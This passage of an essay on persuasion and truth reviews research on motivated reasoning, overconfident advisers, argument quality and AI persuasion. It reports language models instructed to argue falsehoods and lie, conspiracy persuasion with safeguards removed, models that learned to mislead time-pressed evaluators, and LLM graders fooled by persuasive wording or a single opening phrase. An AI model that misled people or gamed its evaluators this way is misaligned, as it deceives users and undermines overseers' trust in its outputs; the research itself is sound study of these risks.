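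In earlier work, the same researchers had only told people about the bias, which changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate, because people expected their opponents to be biased and thought they themselves were immune. Ames might sincerely agree that fees corrupt advisers without suspecting that his own fee has biased him.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel offer another explanation. They argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because someone who believes what he says won't give himself away by seeming nervous. The debating study offers slight support. Judges gave somewhat higher scores to debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to match the side they later drew, but the result was only marginally significant. It also shows at most that belief helps a persuader, not that people acquire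 beliefs for that reason.

### A persuader who means it

Suppose Ames has talked himself into believing that the second shop will make money. He is now sincere and would pass a lie detector test. He would also pass the test Stokke and Fallis suggest for whether truth guides a speaker, provided he would keep quiet about the shop's prospects if he didn't believe this. But he believes it only because he looked for reasons to recommend the shop, and he did that for the fee. If the landlord of the old premises had paid him to recommend staying put, he might have sincerely believed the opposite.

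So the baker can't learn much from Ames's sincerity, though she would still learn a great deal from catching him in a lie. She would learn more by asking what he was being paid to conclude when he did his reading, but even the answer to that won't show how much the fee affected him. The experiments reveal the bias as a difference between two groups, and any single debater might have believed the same thing if he had been assigned the other side. The baker can't see what Ames would have concluded if he had been paid to argue the opposite.

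These results also make the distinction between the two kinds of arguer less clear. Ames may be a reception-optimiser when he decides what to read and a truth-seeker when he honestly reports what he found. Burke too has a side to defend once he has told the baker not to expand and she has started to argue with him.

### Advisers who compete for clients

Advisers have to sell their advice before it can help anyone. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up markets in which advisers sold advice to customers. Advisers were overconfident both when each was paired with a single customer and when they competed with other advisers, but competition made them more overconfident. Overconfidence helped them sell their advice in both cases.

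Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report of Moore's work, describes a version in which buyers guessed weights. Before buying advice, they could see how confident each adviser was but not his answer. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and over the rounds the advisers gave increasingly precise answers. This trend disappeared when each buyer had only one adviser and chose whether to buy from him.

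An overconfident adviser is, by definition, right less often than he says he is, so competition made the advice sound better without a matching gain in accuracy. People usually hope for the reverse from a market. The models of opposed arguers can explain this, because in them a rival helps the audience when he has evidence to show and a reason to show it, while these advisers could compete only on how sure they sounded.

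Feedback on past accuracy helped a little. Isocrates thought that a speaker would guard his character because people believe men of good repute, and in the later rounds buyers did tend to avoid advisers who had already been wrong. But confidence influenced the buyers more, even though they learned who had been wrong far sooner than the baker will find out about her shop.

It is unclear whether such advisers believe their own numbers. Van Zant (2021) distinguishes private overconfidence from *strategic* overconfidence, which advisers deliberately add for an audience. The two need different remedies. Penalizing advisers for errors should reduce the strategic kind, but in the debating study a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy didn't detectably reduce a bias people had already absorbed.

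### When people bullshit

Frankfurt said that people bullshit when they have to talk about more than they know. The psychologist John Petrocelli tested this idea in two experiments in *Antecedents of bullshitting*, using a definition of bullshitting that, like that of soft bullshit, doesn't require deception. People bullshitted when they felt obliged to talk about things they knew little about, and when they expected others to let it pass. They did it less when there were signs that it would be hard to get away with.

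Jarrett (2018), in *Identifying the antecedents of bullshitting*, gives the example of a gym instructor who announced, in the week of a royal wedding, that no country comes close to Britain on big occasions. The instructor probably had no evidence, but everyone was expected to have an opinion and nobody was going to ask for his sources. Ames is in the same position when the baker asks him what the neighbourhood will be like in five years. She can change this by making it clear that she will pay him even if he answers "I don't know", and by asking how he knows when he does give an answer. Petrocelli's results suggest that both would reduce the bullshit, though Ames might just say less.

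Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021), in *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, tested whether practised bullshitters are hard to fool, as one might expect of people who know how it is done. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters*, reports that people who more often bullshitted to impress or persuade others were more likely to fall for fake news, scientific-sounding nonsense, and sentences that sound profound but mean nothing.

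This fits Frankfurt's worry that habitual bullshitters stop paying attention to how things are, but it doesn't show that the habit caused the gullibility. Both are more common among people with lower cognitive ability and a less analytic style of thinking, which may explain part of the link. The finding does count against the idea that people who mislead others must see the truth themselves. Aristotle thought that anyone who could expose a false argument could also make one, but the reverse evidently isn't always true.

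### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

The *argumentative theory* of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain much of this. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Speakers gain by finding reasons that will convince others, while listeners gain by telling good reasons from bad, because believing the wrong person harms them. People should therefore be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. On this view, one-sided reasoning is normal for a speaker, who can leave the objections to his listeners. Schwardmann and colleagues note that, in this theory, people convince themselves as a by-product of gathering reasons to convince others.

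A critic can object that biased search doesn't need an evolutionary explanation of this kind. People may look for supporting reasons because it takes less effort, or, as Trivers and von Hippel think, because believing a claim makes them better at convincing others of it. We can't determine from the debating study which of these accounts is right, as Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge. People also reason well alone, as when an engineer checks a bridge, though a defender can reply that a faculty may have evolved for one purpose and still serve others.

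The debaters are harder to explain, because if people are good judges of one another's arguments, two sides who have argued for an hour ought to end up closer together, and these didn't. Mercier and Sperber explain results like this by arguing that argument improves beliefs when people disagree but share an interest in getting the right answer, as groups do when they solve a problem together. Debaters listen to their opponents in order to rebut them. The narrowing of the left–right gap supports this explanation, because during that hour the debaters did move closer together on the differences they weren't there to defend.

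But the answer also limits what we can expect from the theory. The baker and Ames don't share an interest in the right answer, and Ames's strictness about other people's arguments helps her only if he has no stake in the conclusion. If the theory is right, she might get more help from Ames by showing him a rival's case for another shop, on which he earns nothing either way, and asking what is wrong with it.

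## Whether judgements of reasoning track its soundness

Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on listeners being able to tell good reasons from bad. Testing this requires measuring how sound an argument is separately from how convincing people find it. For a long time, the most influential research on persuasion measured only how convincing people found arguments.

### A circular definition of strength

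In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the issue. On this model, people who have the motive and the ability to think carefully examine the arguments, while others rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or whether everyone else agrees. The quality of the arguments should therefore matter more to people who are thinking hard. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed this prediction.

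If sound arguments win whenever people pay attention, the baker can protect herself from Ames by paying attention. Whether experiments show that sound arguments win depends on how the experimenters decided which arguments were strong. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) describes the procedure that Petty and Cacioppo recommended. One group of people rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The experimenters then build some messages from the high-rated arguments and others from the low-rated ones, and a second group reports its thoughts while reading them. A message counts as strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable, so the procedure doesn't require anyone to check the evidence or the logic.

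*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes O'Keefe's earlier complaint that finding strong arguments more effective with attentive people is like finding that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment failed to find this, the researchers would keep the theory and conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments or hadn't got people to think.

The complaint applies to only part of the model. The definition more or less guarantees that strong arguments do better with attentive people. But the experiments also found that this advantage shrinks when people are distracted or bored, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Still, a fallacy that attentive people liked would count as a strong argument under this definition, so the experiments show that attention makes people respond more to the arguments, but not that it makes them respond more to sound ones.

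### Were the strong arguments any good?

In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe accepted that Petty and Cacioppo's strong messages looked better than their weak ones by ordinary standards. He thought this was the most likely reason the strong messages succeeded, but said that nobody could claim to know this without an independent standard.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* tested the soundness of 18 arguments from Petty and Cacioppo's messages, which argued that American students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. Two judges assessed the arguments using a checklist for each type. For an argument that offers an explanation, for example, one question was whether other explanations were plausible. The arguments that people liked also did better on the checklists. About 3% of the answers counted against these strong arguments,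 compared with 25% for the weak ones.

But the strong arguments also described more pleasant consequences. One strong argument was that the exam would raise graduates' starting salaries, while one weak argument was that it would usefully increase students' anxiety. A student can prefer the higher salaries without considering the evidence that the exam would lead to them. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished how likely an argument makes a consequence seem from how desirable the consequence is. When they had people rate the original arguments, the strong and weak ones differed only in desirability.

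The Dutch researchers who had scored the arguments then ran an experiment that kept the promised benefits the same and weakened only the evidence. In the sound version of their text, average grades rose by 34% at a university that introduced the exam. In the unsound version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could equally explain the rise. The researchers also attributed the claim that the exam improved teaching to a single teacher instead of the Ministry of Education, and supported the claim about graduates' salaries with one example from a hotel and catering school.

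Sixty students each read one version. The unsound arguments persuaded them as much as the sound ones did, even when the text said that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. With only 15 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The students' notes are stronger evidence, because only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts they listed about the text mentioned the flaws.

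The students might have been able to see the flaws if told to look for them, since the researchers had tested in pilots whether readers noticed the flaws and had adjusted the text. But the baker reads Ames's report to learn about the shop, and like the students is not trying to assess the reasoning. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied desirability and evidence separately, and found that texts promising more desirable consequences were more persuasive. Ames already uses this effect when he talks about the customers and not about the rent.

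### What good practice gains a speaker

Another way to avoid the circularity is to choose practices that most people would call good argument and test whether they persuade. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) brings together his meta-analyses of experiments that compared messages with and without such practices.

| What the speaker does | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
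|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| States the conclusion in more detail | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises objections and answers them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises objections without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

The effects are small. If half of all listeners accept the conclusion, a correlation of 0.10 is roughly the difference between persuading 55% and persuading 45%. But every practice in the table except the last helps, so O'Keefe concludes that speakers don't generally have to choose between arguing well and persuading people.

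The result is less reassuring when the speaker is Ames, because he can do all of these things in support of bad advice. He can tell the baker exactly what to sign, name the firm that counted the shoppers, and answer the objections he chooses to raise, even if his premises are false. O'Keefe also notes that most experiments on naming sources used good sources, and that the few with poor ones gave inconsistent results.

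The last row suggests that honesty can make an arguer less persuasive. O'Keefe treats an unanswered objection as a failure to defend one's view, which it often is, but sometimes the objection is good and the speaker has no answer. If Burke tells the baker not to expand and admits that a rival may take the premises if she waits, he tells her something she needs to know, but on average he will persuade her slightly less often than if he had left it out.

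### Scoring the two kinds of quality separately

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, tried to score soundness and persuasiveness for the same arguments. They quote a complaint by O'Keefe and Sally Jackson in 1995 that researchers had neither a general idea of what makes an argument good nor clear definitions of its different qualities, and say that it still held. Their own scheme has three main qualities:

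- *Cogency*: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it.
- *Effectiveness*: the argument persuades its audience, or strengthens existing agreement.
- *Reasonableness*: the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way that its audience can accept, and answers the objections one would expect.

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 short texts from a debating website from 1 to 3 on cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, on eleven narrower qualities, and overall. They measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even for the two experts who agreed most, alpha was only 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.50 for reasonableness. At least two of the three experts gave the same score about nine times in ten, but three people choosing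 at random among three scores would do so 78% of the time.

If one listener finds an argument persuasive and another doesn't, both may be reporting accurately. But when two experts disagree about whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, at least one of them is mistaken, because the premises either support it or they don't.

Scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. This might mean that sound arguments persuade people, but the same experts gave both scores, and nobody measured whether the texts changed any reader's mind. An expert who liked an argument could easily have scored it higher on every measure. Emotional appeal correlated with effectiveness at only 0.31. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the texts didn't appeal to emotion.

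Cogency is also an imperfect measure of how good the reasoning is. A premise counts as acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, because truth is often too hard to establish. Two of the three experts gave the top overall score to a text claiming that companies selling bottled water "get 1000% of the profit", which is impossible.

### A Bayesian measure of strength

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford offer a more exact standard in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They treat the premises as evidence and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should change a listener's belief in the conclusion.

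Suppose the baker thinks the second shop has a 50% chance of success. Ames tells her that the street is busy, and 80% of successful shops are on busy streets, but so are 60% of failed ones. A busy street is therefore about 1.3 times (80/60) as likely if the shop will succeed as if it will fail, so her estimate should rise to 57%. Burke tells her that the landlord can raise the rent steeply. If 10% of successful shops and 40% of failed ones have such a lease, the lease is four times as likely if the shop will fail, and on its own it should lower her estimate from 50% to 20%. Burke's argument is stronger by this measure, whichever one the baker prefers.

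Hahn and Oaksford used this approach to explain why arguments with the same form can differ in strength. "Nobody has found any side effects, so the drug is safe" is a poor argument if nobody has looked, because a dangerous drug would then be just as likely as a safe one to have no reported side effects. The same argument is good if several large trials have looked for side effects. A reader who used a checklist to reject every argument from lack of evidence would miss this difference.

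The measure is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If Ames has convinced the baker that failed shops are hardly ever on busy streets, his argument will be strong given her own probabilities. An observer can calculate how much she should have changed her mind given her beliefs, but needs records of real shops to find out whether those beliefs were right.

### The same content in a different form

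Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping an argument's content the same and changing only how it looks or sounds. Its soundness then stays the same, so any difference in how people receive it must come from something else. O'Keefe's *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) gives the example that people think better of an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

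Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students a short video of a lecturer explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly. In the other, she hunched over her notes and stumbled through the same script. Students who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount when tested. Later experiments with longer lectures gave broadly similar results.

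The experiment is good evidence for Nguyen's worry that people mistake a feeling of clarity for understanding. But both lectures were correct, so it doesn't show that fluency makes people accept a false explanation.

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) came closer to testing that in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain areas in a way that added nothing to the logic. People with no training preferred the good explanations, but irrelevant neuroscience made the circular ones much more satisfying to them. It also swayed students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience. It didn't make explanations more satisfying to experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

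Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect again in 2015, and adding pictures of brains didn't increase it. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. People may therefore be responding more to how deep an explanation seems than to its mention of the brain.

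### When people notice a flaw

Expertise protected people in the neuroscience experiment, but one course wasn't enough. O'Keefe's review also lists knowledge of the subject among the things that help people examine arguments, along with a personal stake in the issue, enjoyment of thinking, and freedom from distraction. But O'Keefe notes that even careful thinkers give a single example too much weight compared with statistics. If Ames tells the baker about one shop that made its owner rich, the baker may remember it better than the failure rate.

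Time matters because checking whether evidence supports a conclusion takes more work than deciding whether one likes the conclusion. Areni and Lutz suggest that this extra work is why people notice undesirable consequences more readily than weak evidence. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes per question, which left little time for checking, and the models in that experiment learned to mislead them.

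Thinking harder about an argument won't reveal some flaws. A careful reader can spot the switch from lectures to tutorials because the text mentions it, but if the researchers had left it out, he would have needed the university's records. Likewise, the baker can't find the rent clause by thinking about what Ames said, so she has to get the lease.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge arguments, because human judges are slow and expensive. How useful such a model is depends on what they check it against. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, but a language model's choice matched the majority's 72% of the time. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that its judge gave higher scores to replies that had changed someone's mind in online debates.

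Both comparisons test whether the judge can predict how people will receive an argument. A judge that had learned which fallacies people fall for would do well on both. Testing whether it recognises sound reasoning requires arguments whose soundness is already known.

Mathematics makes it possible to test whether judgements of reasoning track its soundness. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to solutions and asked 14 language models to grade them. On six sets of problems, all the models were susceptible, and they often scored wrong solutions too highly. Appeals to consistency were particularly effective. The persuasive language had no bearing on whether the mathematics was right, so a judge that checked the steps could have ignored it.

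In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave language models a question, the correct answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply was right. The models often accepted replies that contained no answer, only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". They then trained a judge on examples of such replies, which made it much harder to fool in this way.

Length and tone can also skew judgements. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), Wachsmuth found that programs could learn to predict quality scores moderately well from an argument's text alone, but the scores in the collection were biased by length, so the programs may partly have learned to measure length. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that an answer's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people thought it contained.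 A program trained on those ratings to judge answers could pick up the same bias.

Even when researchers want to measure only persuasiveness, their results depend heavily on the test they use. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 language models on nine published tests of persuasion. The tests included rewriting a text to make it more persuasive, talking a simulated person into eating less meat, and playing a con artist who asks for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25, and it was zero when only the five most advanced models were compared.

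The kind of task seemed to matter more than the choice of judge. When the researchers replaced the model that judged three of the tests, two of the rankings hardly changed, and the third still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three tests of manipulation had almost no correlation with one another or with the other five. With only eight tests, this pattern could be due to chance.

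Scores on the manipulation tests also depended partly on whether a model did what it was asked. In one test, the researchers asked each model to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, and these paragraphs counted as failures to persuade. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A reader who saw only the overall scores could mistake a model's refusal to mislead for an inability to do so.

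## Whether true claims are easier to argue for

Readers miss many flaws in arguments, but true claims might still win more often than false ones. Someone defending a false claim has more to explain away, and listeners have more chances to notice a mistake. If Aristotle was right that true claims are easier to argue for, a fee for persuading people partly rewards being right, and how much it does so depends on how much easier true claims are to argue for.

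In the essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side of a dispute, from asymmetric ones, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because it favours whoever is stronger, and rhetoric is symmetric because a good speechwriter can write for any cause. Alexander thinks logical debate is asymmetric. Ames's confident manner is a symmetric weapon because it makes his good and bad advice equally persuasive, while showing the lease is an asymmetric one because it helps whichever adviser is right about the rent.

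Real conversations mix the two. To measure how much this mixture helps true claims, experimenters give arguers true and false claims to defend and count how many people they convince.

### When one right person convinces a group

Argument favours the truth most clearly when groups solve mathematical and logical problems. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that a group usually solved a mathematics problem if even one member had the right answer.

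A well-known puzzle shows why true claims can be easier to argue for. Anna is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Clara. Anna is married and Clara isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Ben is married. If he is married, he is looking at Clara, who is unmarried, and if he isn't, Anna, who is married, is looking at him. A listener can check this argument in her head without trusting the person who offers it, and nobody can make an equally good argument for "can't tell".

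In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether the group member with the right answer convinces the others because she sounds sure of herself. They gave people written arguments against their own answers, with no sign of how confident the arguer was. Many switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when somebody else was more confident.

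Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for this to happen:

1. The members agree on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to reach the answer.
3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

The baker's question about her second shop meets none of these conditions well. No agreed method predicts a shop's profits, she hasn't read the lease, and she wouldn't recognise the right forecast if she heard it. If Ames knows the answer, he has no motive to demonstrate it.

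### True and false answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which listeners had to rely more on what they were told. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they were promoting.

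| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it didn't.

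Quiz takers ended up with Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this gap reflects what people already knew, since a persuader who said nothing would "succeed" about 70% of the time with right answers and 30% with wrong ones. Compared with the accuracy of people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. The larger drop doesn't show that false claims are easier to argue for, because there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

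One can roughly allow for this by dividing each change by the number of answers that could have changed in that direction. By this measure, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and turned about 22% of the right answers wrong. The figures were about 26% and 11% for the human persuaders, and about 34% and 23% for DeepSeek v3 in a second study. These are net figures, but they suggest that true claims have a real advantage, roughly two to one for Claude and less for DeepSeek.

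Another possible explanation is that people who had the wrong answer were often guessing, and guessers are easier to persuade of any answer, right or wrong. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to know how sure each person was before the conversation.

### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one question, someone sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students knew that the water level falls. (In the canoe, the rock displaces its own weight of water, while on the bottom it displaces only its own volume.)

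Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and gave it permission to lie. In the first four conversations it established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

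This design makes the truth advantage hard to measure in the middle conversations, because an adviser who is always right there also has a good record. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the first conversations with those final conversations in which they had varied the truth of the adviser's answer independently of its record. In the 677 pooled conversations where a model disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% of the time when it was false.

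A ten-point advantage does little to align persuasion with truth. At these success rates, advisers who defended true and false answers equally often and earned a fee for each success would earn about 53% of their fees by defending true answers.

The advantage also depended on how confident people were. Among those who rated their confidence at 50, the model was only about one percentage point more successful when it argued for true answers. Among those who rated it at 90, the difference was about 17 points. The gap grew mainly because confident people who were right were harder to persuade. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90, the model's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right presumably have reasons for their answer that still make sense when somebody attacks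 it.

This is also a reason to doubt the two-to-one ratio in the quiz, since some of it may come from how unsure people were of their wrong answers. Listeners also can't rely on their own confidence to protect them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants gave only 21% of their answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate in it, but no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted persuasion best.

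The third experiment also tested whether the argument mattered, or only how plausible the answer was. Half the participants had no conversation and saw a single line stating that one of the answers was correct. Among people who received no feedback, the model in conversation won agreement with 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones in the first four rounds, counting only the cases where it disagreed with the participant. The single-line hints won agreement with 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so true answers had an advantage only when the model argued for them. But this comparison was exploratory, and the gap between true and false answers in conversations was small in the first round and grew later, so the model's record may have contributed.

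### Arguers who lean towards the truth

A truth advantage might also come from the arguer. Developers train language models largely to give correct answers, and the models in these experiments sometimes stopped defending a wrong one. They conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a falsehood, and only once in the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Nearly half of the concessions came on one puzzle. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and participants had to say on which day it was half its final size. The answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time.

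When Jones and colleagues excluded from the pooled comparison any conversation in which the model conceded, the truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence became stronger. It is hard to say which analysis is fairer. The model may have conceded because the participant had already seen through its argument, in which case excluding the conversation discards evidence of the truth advantage.

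The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, which conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle by then, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded on the remaining questions, in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood. If newer models are simply better at following instructions, people can't count on such concessions to protect them from someone who instructs a model to argue for a falsehood.

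The fourth experiment also put people in the persuader's role. On the final question, human persuaders won agreement 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. Its 15-point gap was not quite statistically significant, and the human gap was not significantly larger. But if the estimates are about right, arguing for the truth helped GPT-5, the better persuader, less than it helped people. At the human rates, about two-thirds of the fees in the earlier example would go to true answers, compared with 55% at GPT-5's rates.

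Because the human persuaders had answered the questions themselves, Jones and colleagues could test whether they argued better for what they believed. Persuaders who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. Those who argued against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when defending the truth and only 26% when defending a falsehood. Persuaders therefore did worst when they knew the right answer and had to defend a false one, whereas Plato's Socrates thought that knowledge makes a liar more reliable. They did best when they had got the question wrong and had to argue for the right answer, so a leaning towards the truth can't be the whole explanation. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen conversations, though.

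In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against it in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the model's claims as true. The experiment is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that conspiracy theorists ignore evidence. But the model argued only against the theories and might have been just as effective arguing for them, so the experiment can't show whether it succeeded because its claims were true or because it argued well.

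In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 2,724 Americans, each of whom was unsure about the theory discussed. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The standard version had similar effects. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that truth has little advantage with people who are unsure.

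When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The instruction removed more material from the false side than from the true one. So facts can help the true side more than the false one when something makes the arguer stick to them, but an arguer who is free to invent them can support either side with claims that look factual. An accurate arguer can still leave things out, as Ames does.

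### Learning from an adviser's record

Listeners who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge the adviser by its past answers. Jones and colleagues tested this by telling some participants the correct answer after each conversation and leaving others to work it out. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people in the fifth conversation, depending on whether its first four answers had been right.

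| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, people unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, people unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, people confident and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, people confident and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied more on advisers that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was just as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

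The third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had been told that the adviser's earlier advice was right, 67% followed the adviser, giving up correct answers in which their average confidence had been 95. Only 38% did so when they hadn't been told. Feedback protected people from the adviser that had always been wrong but made them more vulnerable to the one that had been right until then. Ames could exploit this by giving the baker good advice on several small matters before recommending the shop.

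In the first experiment, after four confirmed mistakes, people still followed the adviser 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the experiments without feedback, people often resisted false answers in the early conversations, but doing so didn't make them more sceptical in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

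People were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated how far the always-wrong adviser had made honest errors at an average of 5.7 out of 7, and how far it had followed instructions to mislead them at 5.9. The adviser was a model following such instructions. So an observer who has the answers can learn from a short record that an adviser is unreliable and still not know whether it is ignorant or trying to mislead.

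A record of being right helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 won agreement 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. They may have received less credit for their right answers because they explained them badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. For example, one human adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

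Liu and colleagues found more signs of learning in their quiz. Claude's success rate in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate for right answers didn't clearly decline. After people had held firmly to a right answer against Claude, they went along with Claude 61% of the time instead of 73%. These analyses were exploratory too. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers and Jones and colleagues didn't, so people may judge an adviser more carefully when mistakes cost them money.

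### Political arguments and the facts in them

The correct answers to most political questions aren't known, so experimenters can't compare arguments for true and false conclusions, but they can check the factual claims an arguer makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale.

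The effects were substantial, and in the first experiment 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that GPT-4's texts on ten divisive issues had no detectable effect on readers' attitudes compared with a neutral text.

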